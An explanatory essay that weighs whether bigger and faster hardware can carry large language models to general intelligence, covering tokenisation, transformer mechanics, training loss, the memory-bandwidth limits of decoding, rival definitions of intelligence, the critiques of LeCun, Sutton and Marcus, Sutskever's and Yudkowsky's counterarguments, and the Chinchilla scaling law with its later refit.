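# Can faster and bigger hardware take large language models to general intelligence, or is next-token prediction a fundamental limit?

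## How a language model writes, and what hardware can change

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text, such as a question, a document or half-written code, by producing small pieces one after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers spend heavily on hardware to train bigger models and run existing ones faster, and many of them expect this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a person. Critics reply that a program that guesses the next piece of text cannot become generally intelligent on any hardware, and that faster chips only make it produce its mistakes sooner. Others think that prediction with enough computation already produces general abilities, and a third group expects AGI to take one or two new ideas as well as scale. Much of the disagreement depends on what people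 mean by "next-token prediction", "scaling hardware" and "general intelligence", and the first two are easier to define once it is clear how the models work.

### Tokens, weights and the transformer

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, either a word or part of one. Developers build the list of tokens by counting which symbols most often appear next to each other and merging them. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure, run on a large body of internet text, yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most of the common words have their own token and rarer words are split into several.

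A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models, passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block first applies attention, which lets one position in the text draw on others. For each position, the model scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in their numbers in those proportions. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", attention can carry information from "dog" to "it". A small neural network in the block then processes each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

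The *weights* are the numbers that determine how the scores come out, what the small networks do, and which list of numbers represents each token. Training sets them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is a *static model*. It applies the same weights to every token and every user, but the text it works from changes during a conversation. If a user corrects a mistake, later answers can improve because the correction is now in the context, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. Once the correction drops out of the context, it has no further effect unless other software saves it and puts it back.

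### What "next-token prediction" refers to

Write a text as tokens x₁ to xₙ. Its probability is a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. This *autoregressive factorisation* is an identity that holds for any distribution over texts, including mathematical proofs and shopping lists, so the formula itself doesn't limit which texts can be modelled. The network, however, only approximates these probabilities. As Baptista and colleagues explain, learning a separate set of weights for every position would take far too much data and storage, so a single set has to estimate every probability, however long the preceding text is. How good those estimates can get is an empirical question, and depends partly on what a transformer can compute.

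Suppose the text is "The cat sat", with one token per word. A model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as an opening, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "sat" 0.25 after "The cat". The product is 0.0005, or one in two thousand. The *training loss* is the sum of the negative logarithms of the same three numbers:

−ln 0.1 − ln 0.02 − ln 0.25 = 2.30 + 3.91 + 1.39 = 7.60

Training adjusts the weights to lower this sum. If an adjustment raises the probability of "sat" to 0.5, the loss falls to 6.91. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, according to Baptista and colleagues. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If "sat" follows "The cat" in half of all cases, the best probability is 0.5, and assigning it 1 would raise the loss. The formula accounts for truth and usefulness only so far as the text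 reflects them.

To write, the model runs the same calculation on the text so far. The software uses the resulting probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This loop is called *autoregressive generation*. During training on text, the earlier tokens always come from a real document, whereas in the loop they include tokens generated in earlier steps.

People use "next-token prediction" to mean the training objective, the output loop, or a model that has had no other kind of training. In *reinforcement learning*, developers keep the loop but change the objective. The model writes whole answers, each answer gets a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Baptista and colleagues describe a version in which the reward approximates human preferences, and training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too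 far from the earlier model. The reward applies to the whole answer, so there is no given next token to match. A reward can also come from an outcome, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Current systems are trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text, so "a model trained only to predict the next token" describes them poorly. Many also write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning tokens that come before the answer. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe such reasoning models as producing a long sequence of "thoughts" before the user sees any of the reply. The other two senses of next-token prediction still apply, because most of the text training uses the next-token loss and the loop still generates every token of an answer, including the reasoning.

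Arguments about next-token prediction can depend on either sense of the term. The claim that small errors pile up over a long answer is about the loop. Reinforcement learning leaves the loop in place, though it may change how often the model errs or recovers. The claim that imitating text cannot teach a certain ability is about the objective, so changing the objective is directly relevant to it. An argument that assumes text is the model's only training signal is out of date.

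### What "scaling hardware" refers to

Using more computation for training produces a model with different weights, and often more of them. Its prediction loss is usually lower. Formulas called scaling laws relate this loss to the amount of computation.

*Inference compute* is the computation spent on each answer. Using more of it can improve the answer without changing the model's weights. The model can write a longer chain of thought, or it can make several attempts from which a *verifier* picks one. A verifier is anything that checks an output, such as a test suite or a proof checker.

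Running a model on a faster chip with the same settings does not change its weights or the probabilities of its answers. A chip that is ten times as fast gives an answer in a tenth of the time, but the answer is just as likely to be wrong. So the complaint that faster hardware only produces mistakes faster is correct if speed is all that changes.

Extra speed usually leads to more computation per answer, though, because someone willing to wait thirty seconds gets ten times as many tokens of reasoning from the faster chip. Speed can also help with training. Baptista and colleagues note that training on existing text does not require the model to generate anything, while reinforcement learning requires it to write the answers that get scored. Faster generation should therefore shorten reinforcement learning, or fit more of it into the same time.

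### Why writing is slow

In the first phase, prefill, a language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, because they are available from the start. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the chip in prefill fetches a table of weights from memory and multiplies it by many tokens at once, but in decode it has to fetch the table again for each token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts decode at about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights read. Graphics processors (GPUs), the standard chips for this work, can do far more operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so most of their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data.

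Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units, limits how fast a model can write for a single user. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026). At that rate, reading the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes about 21 milliseconds. The chip must read them all for each token, so a single user can get at most 48 tokens a second, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic.

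Some models, known as mixtures of experts, reduce the amount of data read by using only part of their weights for each token, although the chips still have to store all of them. Operators also serve many users in one batch, so the chips can read the weights once for the whole batch. Batching does not help with the cache of intermediate results for the text so far, since each user has a different one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the attention step, which reads this cache, is limited by bandwidth at any batch size. Trends in chip design have not helped much either. Ma and Patterson report that one measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

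Fast inference chips reduce the time spent fetching weights by keeping them in memory on the chip itself, which is much quicker to read. By Stratechery's figures, the latest chip from Cerebras has some 6,000 times the H100's bandwidth and about half its memory. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), a watt of power produces more tokens in this phase when spent on bandwidth than on arithmetic. But Ma and Patterson of Google, which designs competing chips, say that language models soon outgrew on-chip memory and that both Cerebras and its rival Groq later had to add external memory. Groq's newer design instead spreads a model over many chips.

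Ma and Patterson propose storing the weights in stacked flash memory, which would give about ten times the capacity and make room for much larger models. Frequent writes wear flash out, so the proposal depends on the weights staying fixed during use. A model that kept learning after deployment would presumably need a different kind of memory, at least for the weights that changed.

### What would count as general intelligence

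The most common definitions of general intelligence are based on what a system can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) surveys rival definitions. OpenAI's is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and another requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Under definitions like these, a system that does most intellectual work well qualifies however it became competent, including through a vast training run.

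In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with unlimited data. A larger training set may therefore raise a model's scores on every test without raising its intelligence in Chollet's sense. He also distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. His example of a skill program is a trained game-playing network, though he allows such a program a working memory and some ability to adapt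 within its task.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a February 2026 speech that human-level intelligence requires an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves, and that no robot can yet do what a cat can do (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). By this standard, a model could do all the world's desk work and still lack human-level intelligence.

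LeCun also rejects the word "general". He argues that humans are specialists who don't notice their own limitations, and his favourite evidence is how poorly they play chess compared with a computer. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his exchange with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", and Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but claims that brains and AI foundation models have an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply that time and memory are always limited, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all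 possible problems.

Both points can be true, since one concerns what an architecture could learn in principle and the other concerns what it learns with limited resources. Surprisingly little of this depends on the facts about humans. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, but still concludes that machines should be measured against human tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms and would replace "general" with adaptability, meaning how fast a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. In July 2026 LeCun had a similar exchange with Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, in which they judged the same systems by different standards.

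Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance could certify the claim. Those based on a profile of mental abilities or on efficiency at learning skills did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing human labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The disagreement between definitions is more durable because they measure different things, so better test scores could settle the question under one definition and leave it open under another.

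## The case that token prediction is a dead end

Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus all expect scaled-up language models to fall short of general intelligence, but for different reasons, so refuting one argument would not refute the others. LeCun objects to what the models learn from and how they arrive at an answer. Sutton objects that they have no goal, and Marcus thinks statistical learning needs to be combined with explicit rules.

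LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. Its abstract, reproduced in Benzon's post *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes an agent with a *world model*, an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will develop, including after its own actions. LeCun's view of language models has stayed much the same since. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 saying that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI. In September 2026 he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that they were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

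### How much a child sees

LeCun argues that text is too narrow a channel to learn about the world from, and supports this by comparing the data that reach a language model with the data that reach a small child. In the 2024 version, from Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 20 terabytes (TB). A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve carried about 20 megabytes (MB) a second:

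16,000 × 3,600 s × 20 MB/s ≈ 1,150 TB

The child is ahead by more than fifty to one, although a person would need 170,000 years to read the model's text.

The child's lead depends heavily on the assumed data rate of the optic nerve and the size of the training set. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the assumptions behind the figure of 20 MB a second: two eyes, a million nerve fibres per eye, and ten bytes a second per fibre. At one byte a second per fibre, the rate is 2 MB a second and the child's total drops to about 115 TB. That is less than twice the size of a training set of 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 60 TB at three bytes per token, because training sets have also grown. Some estimates of the optic nerve's rate are as low as one megabit a second, which would give the child about 7 TB, far less than the model.

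LeCun has changed his figures too. In a later debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, he put the child's total at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 TB, and said the largest language models train on about as much. The Decoder's report of the debate still gives the older rate of 20 MB a second, which would make the total ten times larger. He concluded that a child learns about gravity and the permanence of objects within months, while no robot can clear a dinner table. His argument has shifted from the amount of data, which was the 2024 comparison, to how much a learner gets out of it.

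Bytes are a poor measure of that. At 2 MB a second, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing. A sentence saying that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain takes up less than a hundred bytes, and the reader learns this without going there. When Fridman put a similar objection to him, LeCun agreed that language is already compressed but argued that redundancy is an advantage. In *self-supervised learning*, the data supply their own targets because the system predicts a hidden part from the rest. This works only if the parts are related, and in video they are related in far more ways than in text. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that what matters is the structure a learner can find in the data, which comparing bytes doesn't measure.

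Children born blind are another difficulty, because they get none of the optic nerve's data and can still grow up as intelligent as anyone else. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their intelligence doesn't refute LeCun's broader claim that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which he says could even be simulated. But it does make it hard to believe that the number of visual bytes explains much.

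Comparing only language gives a much larger gap, in the other direction. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a deliberately high estimate, would hear about 105 million words in four years. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, more than 140,000 times as many. This is good evidence that people need far less language than these models do to learn a language, even though the child also has help from the other senses and from evolution. The gap counts heavily against language models under Chollet's efficiency-based definition of intelligence, but under a definition based on performance it matters only if developers run out of training text.

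If text is too narrow, developers can add pictures and video, as they already do. LeCun told Fridman that this was "cheating", because language then makes up for a vision system that has not learned good representations by itself. He needs a separate argument about prediction to show that adding video won't work.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. LeCun says that nobody can give a probability to every possible next frame of a video (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with over 24,000 digits.

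The size of this number doesn't settle the matter, because a text of a thousand tokens also has far too many possible versions to list, and language models handle that by predicting one token at a time. Developers can cut video frames into small squares, turn the squares into something like tokens and predict those. LeCun answers that people have tried this and it works badly, because most of what the model has to predict isn't in its input. When a camera pans across a room, a model might predict that more wall will come into view, and perhaps a lamp, but it can't predict what the painting on the wall looks like or what texture the carpet has. If training scores the model on every detail, the model uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could guess.

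He points out that scientists omit such details. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume, without using the positions of individual molecules. LeCun wants machines to learn representations that leave out whatever is unpredictable, and to predict what remains. His company, AMI Labs, is working on such a design, called JEPA.

LeCun's evidence comes mostly from experience. He told Fridman that he and colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting it, using many kinds of network, and that it had been "a complete failure". Networks that learned by filling in missing parts of images also did worse at recognising objects than the same networks trained on labelled images. Ten years of failure at a well-funded laboratory is fairly strong evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that it has no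 solution, especially as LeCun favours a rival method. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, companies already use world models to make photorealistic images and to train self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind has announced plans for very large generative world models. A realistic picture doesn't prove that the system understands physics, but the claim that generating video cannot work looks weaker than it did in 2024.

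The argument also does not apply to text. LeCun accepts that language already leaves out most of the unpredictable detail, which is why predicting words directly works so well. The argument therefore matters much more if general intelligence requires the abilities of a cat than if it means doing most intellectual work.

### Planning by imagining outcomes

LeCun's third argument is that a language model does not plan. Given the state of the world s at time t and a possible action a, a world model f predicts the next state:

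sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

A system with such a model can try out a sequence of actions before taking them. It applies f once for each action, measures how far the final state is from the goal, and adjusts the actions until the distance is small. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s. Someone who wants to move a bottle across a table does something similar by imagining what a push would do.

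Autoregressive generation does not include a trial run like this. LeCun accepts that a language model can write a good plan for a trip from New York to Paris, because people have described many such trips. He expects it to fail in a situation unlike those in its training, where a person would work out the consequences of each option. Developers try to fill the gaps by having experts write model answers, but there are endless possible questions. He told Manyika that a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" on a question that nobody prepared it for. He also makes an independent argument that small errors build up over a long output.

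The planning argument is strongest against what LeCun calls a "pure LLM". He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of search and no longer counts these systems as pure. Reasoning models also try an approach in their chain of thought, drop it when it isn't working and start again. In 2024 LeCun told Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan". In his 2026 conversation with Manyika he argued that search should take place in an abstract space instead of among tokens. That is a narrower claim about which kind of search works better, and supporting it requires comparing the two.

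LeCun's alternative also has a gap in planning. Getting from an office in New York to Paris takes a plan at several levels, from catching a flight down to standing up from a chair. LeCun told Fridman that nobody in AI knew how to train a system to learn the right levels.

However, in July 2026 he described language models as useful and good with sequences of symbols, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He also told Manyika that code and mathematics suit them because a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can rate its own attempts and learn from the ratings. Most questions have no such check and need a person to judge the answer.

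### Sutton on goals and experience

Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a September 2025 interview (Patel's *Richard Sutton*) that a model that imitates text lacks the kind of goal that intelligence requires. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton replied that tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them, so its predictions change nothing in the world. Without a goal, in his view, no answer is better or worse than another, and nothing that happens in use can show whether what the model learned was right.

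Sutton also distinguishes predicting what a person would say from predicting what will happen. Someone who reads medical records learns what doctors did for patients with a fever, while someone who treats patients sees which of them recover and may discover that the doctors were wrong. He calls the second kind of learning "experience" and wants AI to be based on it. He and David Silver argued for this in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

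Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply when asked. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the prediction turns out wrong, meaning nothing in it will change. This is true of a static model's weights, though the unexpected reply does enter the context and can affect the next answer. Sutton is less convincing when he says that these models predict only what they themselves should say. Their training texts include both sides of conversations, as well as experiments and their results, and the loss covers all of it. But training on existing text never shows a model the results of its own actions.

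Reinforcement learning can give a language model a goal. Patel pointed out that language models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the method wouldn't extend to other fields. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out what follows from a set of assumptions, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned by acting. So his complaint that these models lack a goal applies to training on text, and he needs a further reason to think text is a bad place to start.

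That reason comes from Sutton's 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. It claims that over about seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation, mainly search and learning, have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Many people have read it as an argument for scaling language models. Sutton partly agrees, since the models use enormous amounts of computation, but he says they also build in a lot of human knowledge, and the internet contains only so much of it. A system that learns by acting can generate more data for as long as it has computing power. Sutton therefore wants more computation, used to learn from experience instead of imitation. He expects systems that learn this way to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

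The game-playing program AlphaZero supports Sutton's view. It surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo by learning entirely from its own games, without human knowledge. But unlike running a company, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Sutton concedes that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle. He says it always has been in practice because researchers get locked into it, though he admits he is speculating about why. He also says that his "bitter lesson" is an observation about one period of history and need not hold for the next seventy years. His argument is a reason to doubt that language models are the final design, but a weak reason to call them a dead end, since reinforcement learning on top of them already uses experience.

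Sutton and Patel disagree most sharply about how much people learn by imitation. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that animals learn by trial and error and by prediction, not from examples of correct behaviour. Patel answered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, a skill with so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but called it "a small thing" on top of basic learning. Skills learned by imitation may be a small share of what brains do, but they include most of what employers pay for. Someone who defines general intelligence by economically valuable work therefore has good reason to take imitation more seriously than Sutton does.

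Generalisation is an unsolved problem for his own programme too. He told Patel that nothing in the usual training method for neural networks makes them generalise well to new situations, and that the field has no good automated methods for this. Networks that learn from experience would have the same problem. He also stresses that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, so it must keep learning on the job, which raises the separate question of fixed weights.

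### Marcus on scale and symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued that networks trained on statistics learn the patterns of language without reliably grasping logic or causes. As The Decoder notes, he wants to combine them with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. For instance, the rule for long multiplication works for numbers of any length, while a network that learned from examples may make mistakes on numbers longer than those it has seen.

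Marcus makes a separate argument about scale. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he wrote that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that these laws are only observations and may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did. LeCun was among those who publicly mocked the essay. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed. His main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Musk said had 15 times the computation of Grok 2. When Marcus tried it, it made up an earthquake in Montana and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

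We can't tell from a few striking mistakes how often a model fails, or whether the larger model fails less. Marcus's point about the industry's change of direction was stronger. By then companies were putting much of their effort into making models reason for longer when they answer, as well as into bigger training runs. Marcus expected the longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can produce large amounts of checked data, and less with open-ended problems. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thinks the field has moved from an "age of scaling" to a new age of research with big computers. But Transformer itself concluded in July 2026 that scaling still worked and that there was little hard evidence it would soon stop.

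These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the meaning of "scaling" has changed. Marcus argued against the idea that more data and more chips would be enough on their own. The recent systems also needed reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and those methods improve with more computation. Marcus wrote that scaling might be part of the solution, and many of his opponents agree.

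### Expert opinion in 2025, and the results since

Many other researchers shared Marcus's doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. Their answers depended on what they counted as a current approach. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning already existed, and respondents could have counted them either as a current approach or as the new idea that current approaches lacked.

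The most dramatic results since then have come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He published the argument as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and said that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, quote Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran the check on his own computer and had seen at least three others. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that Alpöge released no human-readable proof, and that Lean does not check whether the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis.

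If the proof holds, it is evidence against the view that these systems only repeat what they have read. It doesn't refute the critics' more careful claims, because a proof checker provides the kind of feedback that LeCun and Sutton say is missing elsewhere, and Marcus could add that Lean is a symbolic system. But an exception that covers research mathematics is large, so "dead end" is a misleading description of a method that fails mainly where nobody can easily check the answers.

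NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply to Musk, who had announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while no car can drive itself in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

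Driving is an odd example to use against token prediction, though. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, and Transformer describes their systems as something other than language models. If these systems also need vastly more practice than a teenager, the inefficiency LeCun points to is a problem for current machine learning in general, and giving up next-token prediction would not be enough to fix it.

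## The case that prediction with enough computation is sufficient

People who think prediction can lead to general intelligence accept that most of a language model's training consists of guessing the next token, but they claim that this guessing has no natural limit. A model can keep improving its guesses by learning more about the people who write text and the real events that much of it describes. With enough computation, training should therefore produce whatever abilities the guesses require, including reasoning.

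### Text as a projection of the world

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective is about to reveal the culprit, and the next word is the culprit's name. Someone who knows only the style of detective novels can guess that a character's name comes next, but giving the right name a high probability requires following the clues. Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts text, the more it understands. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network that predicts it well has to represent the process that produced it.

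Sutskever had some early evidence. Before GPT-1, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that one unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Presumably the network learned the distinction because angry and happy reviewers go on to write different things. Sutskever also pointed out that models trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue. His explanation was that visual information gets into text slowly, so a model can learn it from text but needs far more words than a person does. If he is right, LeCun's complaint that text is too narrow a channel is mostly about how much text a model needs.

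In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that prediction can also require more intelligence than humans have. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633. A model that has to predict what follows 8,633 must find its factors, which is much harder. Similarly, a scientist can run an experiment and report the result, while the model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment. Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them, since an actress who can predict your exact mistakes and perform them on stage need not be as error-prone as you are.

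This answers the common objection that a model trained on human text can't get past human level, but only by showing that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level. When Patel raised the objection in 2023, Sutskever suggested asking the model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people. Sutskever said this should work to a decent degree but not indefinitely. His guess is plausible, but he had no experiment to support it. He also said that the exact paradigm of the time was probably not the form AGI would take.

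Adam Brown defended current models on similar grounds in his debate with LeCun, which The Decoder reported. He compared next-token training to evolution, in which a simple rule, leaving more offspring, eventually produced brains. He also cited models that solved Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data, and research that found internal pathways for doing mathematics that nobody had programmed. Brown saw no sign of saturation and expected more data and computation to keep improving the results. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people also predict what their senses will register next, at the same level of description at which a language model predicts tokens.

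The comparison with evolution is a good argument that a simple objective can produce complex behaviour, but a much weaker one that prediction is sufficient for general intelligence. Bacteria have been under the same pressure to reproduce for billions of years without evolving the ability to do mathematics. Whether an objective produces intelligence depends on what it is applied to and which solutions are easiest to reach.

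### From perfect prediction to better prediction

The detective novel and the list of primes show what a perfect predictor would have to do. Real models are imperfect, and they can get better at prediction without getting any closer to the ability that perfect prediction would require. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. But it can lower its loss on the list by learning that primes above five end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and that longer products have longer factors, neither of which brings it closer to a method of factoring.

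Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised a version of this problem. The loss a particular system will reach depends on its design and limits, so the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to it. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he meant only that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. That is true, but as one of them noted, it is also true of almost any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Showing that prediction is sufficient also requires evidence about what models actually learn in training.

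A second gap comes from averaging. Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and a better model gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11, which lowers the average loss over the whole book by about 0.00002. Making every token just 1% more probable would lower the average some 450 times as much. So a model could lower its average loss a good deal by getting better at ordinary phrasing and still be unable to identify the culprit, and learning to solve the mystery would hardly change the average.

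Training still encourages deduction, because the same skill helps a model predict court judgments, accident reports and proofs, and the benefits add up over a large body of text. But nobody can tell from the average loss alone whether a model has the skill.

### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws describe that average. The most influential one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion weights each, on different amounts of text. They fitted their results with this formula:

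L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

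To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Increasing the number of weights tenfold divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, so it falls from 0.083 to 0.038. The total loss drops by a little over 2%, to 1.89. This means the typical probability the model gives the correct next token (a geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.1%.

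The constants themselves were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of the dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published constants made the errors worse. The two versions give the following losses:

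| Model | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the weights | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Ideal predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Adding weights has almost the same effect under the published and refitted constants, but Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor under the published constants and 0.16 above it under the refitted ones. Any claim about how much room for improvement remains therefore depends on the floor, which researchers can only estimate by extrapolation.

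Extrapolation is a general weakness of the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) confirms that the formula describes the original data well. But when the researchers fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, its errors grew as the gap in computation widened. The formula summarizes experiments from 2022 and may not hold at a thousand times their scale.

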